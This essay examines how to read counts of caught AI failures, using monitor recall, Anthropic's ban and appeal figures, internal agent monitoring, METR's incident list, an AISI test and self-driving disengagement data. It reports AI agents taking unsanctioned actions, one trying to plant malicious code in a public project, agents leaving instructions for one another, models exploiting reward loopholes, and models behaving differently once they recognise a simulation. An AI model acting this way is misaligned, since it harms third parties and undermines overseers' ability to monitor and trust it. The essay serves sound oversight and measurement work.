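Suppose an AI system has 500 failures a month, and a monitor with 80% recall catches 400 of them. The developer then raises the monitor's recall to 95%, and the next month it catches 475. The count has risen by 19%, although the system fails just as often. Only 25 failures now get past the monitor instead of 100, so people are probably safer in the month with the higher count.

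False alarms can distort the picture even more. Say the first monitor raised 500 alarms to catch its 400 failures, and the second raised 1,900 to catch its 475. Alarms have almost quadrupled. Someone who knows the precision and recall can correct for this:

real failures = alarms × precision ÷ recall

This gives 500 × 0.80 ÷ 0.80 = 500 for the first monitor and 1,900 × 0.25 ÷ 0.95 = 500 for the second. Calculating a failure rate also requires the exposure, and estimating harm requires the severity. Few published counts include all of this information.

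| Kind of count | Example | Exposure given? | Precision given? | Recall given? | Severity given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned for misuse | 11.4 million at one developer, January–June 2026 | No | No, but appeals offer a hint | No | No |
| Alarms from monitors on AI agents | About 50 agent runs a week sent to human reviewers | Partly | No | No | No |
| Failures found in tests | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, July 2026 | Yes | In effect, since experts reviewed the cases | No | Yes |
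| Human takeovers of self-driving cars | 9 in 863,111 miles at one company, 2022 | Yes | No | No | No |

### Banned accounts

Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reported the 11.4 million bans. Its first published figure was 1.1 million, for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). Bans fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025, rose to 1.45 million in the second half, and then increased nearly eightfold to 11.4 million in the next six months.

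Misuse may have grown, Claude may have gained users, or Anthropic may have become better at finding violations. The company doesn't say how many accounts were active, so we can't calculate a rate. The total also counts accounts rather than people, so one spammer can add thousands to it.

The stated grounds for a ban have widened too. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its usage policy, which sets out what people may not do with Claude. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) had added violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. Somebody who signs up from an unsupported country to plan a holiday could therefore be counted in a figure that many readers take as a measure of misuse. The new wording can't explain the eightfold jump by itself, because it already applied to the 1.45 million, but Anthropic may have started enforcing some of the rules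 more strictly.

Appeals give a rough idea of how many bans are mistaken. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3% of those appealed, according to the blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11%. If the people who didn't appeal were innocent at the same rate, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans were mistakes. If every innocent person appealed and won, only the 42,000 reversed bans were mistakes, or 0.4%. The truth probably lies in between, since an innocent customer has more reason to appeal than a scammer with many other accounts. Mistaken bans also do harm, and the same blog post describes reports of whole companies losing access to Claude.

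Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse material resemble the recall example. The company made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from comparing uploads with known images, and another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for previously unconfirmed images. Adding such a classifier to a system without one would raise the number of reports by about 15%, even if people uploaded the same material.

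The total number of bans doesn't measure severity, but Anthropic has assessed the risk of a small sample of banned accounts. According to Goargula AI News (2026), it examined 832 accounts involved in cyberattacks between March 2025 and March 2026, and the share it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The share may have risen because attackers became more dangerous or because investigators got better at spotting the dangerous ones. The sample is also too small and too unusual to represent millions of bans.

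Some bans also come too late to count as near misses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group had already stolen more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Another had taken more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. The bans may have prevented further thefts, but the victims had already been harmed. Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were notable and that they aren't typical of misuse, so we can't use them to estimate how much harm an average ban prevents.

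### Alarms from monitors

Anthropic also monitors the AI agents that its staff use, though not all of them. A first monitor flags suspicious runs, a second stage removes false positives, and about 50 runs a week reach human reviewers, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment of its own risks.

The weekly figure would rise if Anthropic monitored more agents and fall if the second stage became stricter. In August 2026, Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its advanced agents (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A higher figure that autumn would therefore be weak evidence that agents had become worse.

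Human review makes the alarms more precise, but reviewers can dismiss real problems as false alarms, as Anthropic found in a separate check of the practice tasks it uses to train models. If reviewers of agent runs do the same, the count of confirmed failures will be too low, and the monitor will look less precise than it is.

A count of zero caught failures may only mean that nobody was monitoring for them. From May 2025 to April 2026, a filter for dangerous biological requests and its logging were both off on a system in which contractors talked to Claude and rated its answers, so none of the 133 million conversations could raise an alarm. A later scan flagged 1,197 transcripts, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's staff read 62 high-risk conversations that did not come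 from its testers and found none that gave an attacker usable help, so there was apparently no serious misuse.

Anthropic's search for its models' break-ins at other organisations in 2026 is another example. The company first found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, then a fourth in a batch that the first search had missed. Finally, it scanned 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious. The first search gives a rate of 1 in 47,000 transcripts, and the last gives 1 in 120 million. Neither rate measures how often Claude would do this in a test that accidentally left it connected to the internet, because we don't know how many of the transcripts came from such tests.

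Anthropic also checked whether its current safeguards would have stopped the three main incidents. The filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three, and those on its coding agent would have blocked two. This is useful evidence about recall, but three cases are very few. Even if they were a random sample of such incidents, catching all three would be compatible with recall as low as 37%, and catching two with recall as low as 14%. Planting many more staged failures would narrow these ranges, as would comparing what two independent monitors catch, much as hospitals can compare staff reports with patients' records.

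### Failures found in tests

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic and 3 from OpenAI. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models' behaviour, and a developer that published nothing would have no public cases, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

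METR notes that none of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to get onto the list, so the list can't show that such agents are rare. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

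The list also has no denominator. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and included only those it found most interesting. Anthropic gave a rough denominator for its training tasks. It stopped changing them for about a month in spring 2026 to check them, and flagged over 10% for problems ranging from misconfiguration to ways of earning a reward without doing the work. The next check could flag more or fewer, depending on how thorough it is.

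A fixed test avoids many of these problems, because the tester knows the number of runs and can examine every one. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an *Incident Report* on one such test that had gone wrong. AISI had set agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer refused to approve it, and AISI found no resulting harm.

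AISI's security team spotted unusual data leaving a test system, which led it to a single run. AISI found the other nine by reviewing the full set of runs. If it had counted only alarms, it would have recorded one bad run instead of 10. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists the whole episode as one incident, so the same events can count as 1, 10 or 19.

AISI gives the number of runs for the two models that misbehaved, so we can work out a rate for each.

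| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | about 10% to 36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | about 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | about 4% to 15% |

The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would be unlikely to be due to chance if the runs were independent, but they were not entirely independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. Several of the nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore stem from one agent's behaviour, in which case the intervals in the table are too narrow. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the task seem impossible without going out of bounds, and a model that happened to get more of these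 runs would look worse.

Even a perfect version of this test would show only how often these models overstep under these conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and the challenge was hard. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

To estimate the number of bad runs in real use from AISI's test, an analyst would need to know how often real tasks resemble the test and how agents behave in the other tasks. Suppose that customers run 10 million agent tasks, and 1 in 100,000 is like AISI's challenge. At a rate of 8%, those 100 tasks would produce 8 bad runs. But if agents also overstepped in 1 in 10,000 ordinary tasks, those tasks would produce about 1,000 more, so nearly all the bad runs would come from tasks that AISI's test doesn't cover.

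The rate is more useful for comparing models, because the tester can give each one the same test. Anthropic built a simulation of a flawed cybersecurity exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. If Anthropic judged every run by the same standard, better detection could not explain that drop. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about assuming that they would behave the same way in the real world. A fixed test can also become less informative if developers train models on similar tasks.

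Despite these problems, Trout and colleagues want insurers to use test scores as "quasi-actuarial data" when pricing coverage for AI agents. They argue that AI changes too fast for insurers to wait for records of past losses, which would describe models that customers no longer use. This is a good reason to prefer test scores to old claims, but an insurer would still have to find out how large a loss, in dollars, to expect at a given score.

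### A model held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This was a caught failure because OpenAI found the problem before the public could use the model.

Counting a caught failure as harm averted requires an estimate of the harm if the model had been released minus the harm without the release. The harm with the release depends on how often the model would have overstepped in customers' tasks, how much damage it would have done, and how much of this other safeguards would have stopped. If customers had given the model 100 million tasks and it had overstepped in 1 in 10,000, it would have overstepped 10,000 times. If filters and human approval had stopped 95% of those, 500 would have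 remained. If 1 in 50 of those had damaged something, the release would have caused 10 harmful events.

The second part depends on what people do instead. If they give the same tasks to an older model that oversteps half as often, and the other safeguards work just as well, 5 harmful events will occur and shelving the new model will have averted 5. If they switch to a competitor's model that is just as unreliable, shelving the new model will have averted none. If OpenAI fixes the model and releases it a few months later, only the harm averted during those months would count.

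AISI's agents were running in its own research environment, and AISI warns that agents can cause harm in internal or privileged settings as well as through public misuse. Holding back a public release doesn't reduce the risk from internal use if staff keep running the model. This doesn't mean OpenAI was wrong to wait. A company doesn't need a precise estimate to decide against releasing a model that won't stay within its limits, but anyone trying to count the accidents prevented does need one.

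### Human takeovers of self-driving cars

California's reports on self-driving cars are the longest public series of caught AI failures. From 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing these cars on public roads to report their "disengagements" each year. A disengagement occurred when a car was switched out of self-driving mode because the technology had failed or the driver had to take over immediately for safety.

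Google's first report covered 424,331 miles between September 2014 and November 2015. The car detected a failure and handed over control 272 times, and the driver stepped in for safety another 69 times. Google then simulated those 69 cases without the driver's intervention and found that the car would have hit something in 13 of them. This gives a collision probability of about 19% had the driver not stepped in, an estimate that most counts of near misses lack, although it relies on the simulator being realistic.

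The figures soon became hard to compare because each company had to judge which takeovers had been necessary for safety. For 2018, Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, reported 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles, and Apple reported 872. Apple counted nearly every takeover for part of the year, then switched to counting only events that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. By that narrower definition, it had about 0.5 per 1,000 miles. Most of the apparent gap between the two companies therefore came from what Apple chose to count.

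Companies also tested in different places, and a car on an empty suburban road will need less help than one in central San Francisco. A company could lower its disengagement rate by staying out of the city. It could also tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would lower the rate but make testing more dangerous. In 2020 Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, called it a myth that disengagements showed whether cars were ready for the public.

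Cruise's record later supported him. In 2022, it reported 9 disengagements in 863,111 miles, or one per 96,000 miles, while Waymo reported one per 17,000. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, reported in 2025 that Waymo's driverless cars had about 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had.

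One terrible crash can't show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous overall, and Waymo has an interest in its own results. But the disengagement figures didn't predict that Waymo, which had the worse figure, would do better. They also describe test cars with a driver ready to take over. Once a company removes that driver, the main evidence has to come from crashes.

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report within ten days any collision involving injury or property damage. Since 2021, federal regulators have also required crash reports from companies nationwide. In April 2025, California's motor vehicle department proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports on failures of the driving system and on cars that get stuck in the road.

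Developers of AI agents have also begun to publish figures on how often people intervene. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of Anthropic's research, reports that Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session with its coding agent, Claude Code, in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which suggests that people intervened less because it needed less help. But they were also giving it more autonomy, and users who have stopped checking will intervene less even when the agent is making mistakes.

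### Why developers publish, and what critics say

Anthropic said that transparency was essential for trust and accountability when it began publishing its figures on bans and appeals. Its reports on misuse are also meant to help other developers recognise similar attacks and to give governments a clearer view of the threats. Detailed cases serve those purposes well even if nobody can calculate a rate from them. They can also prompt other companies to look for incidents of their own. Anthropic began the search described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) after OpenAI disclosed an incident, and the report encouraged other AI companies to search their own records.

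Some critics object to that timing. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that one break-in went undetected for about three months and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The office found nothing to suggest that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic has since added live monitors that catch this behaviour reliably in its own tests. It also admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

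The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the new models' power. This is hard to believe of the AISI incident, because AISI has no model to sell and the report embarrassed it. Suspicion of advertising is more reasonable for case studies that a company selects and writes about its own product.

Outsiders also have trouble checking what the companies leave out. Anthropic described some specific gaps in its monitoring only in the unredacted version of its August risk report, to keep them out of search engines and training data. ai.rud.is calls this reasonable but still a loss of transparency. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the report covers events only up to mid-July and that the trust that could have requested an external review did not do so.

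Publishing can also put honest companies at a disadvantage. If the public treats every disclosed failure as a sign of danger, a developer that searches 481 million transcripts will look worse than one that searches none. An outside investigator can help by checking how thoroughly each company searched. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the break-ins for at least eight weeks, with access to its employees and to transcripts from outside the period when the break-ins happened.
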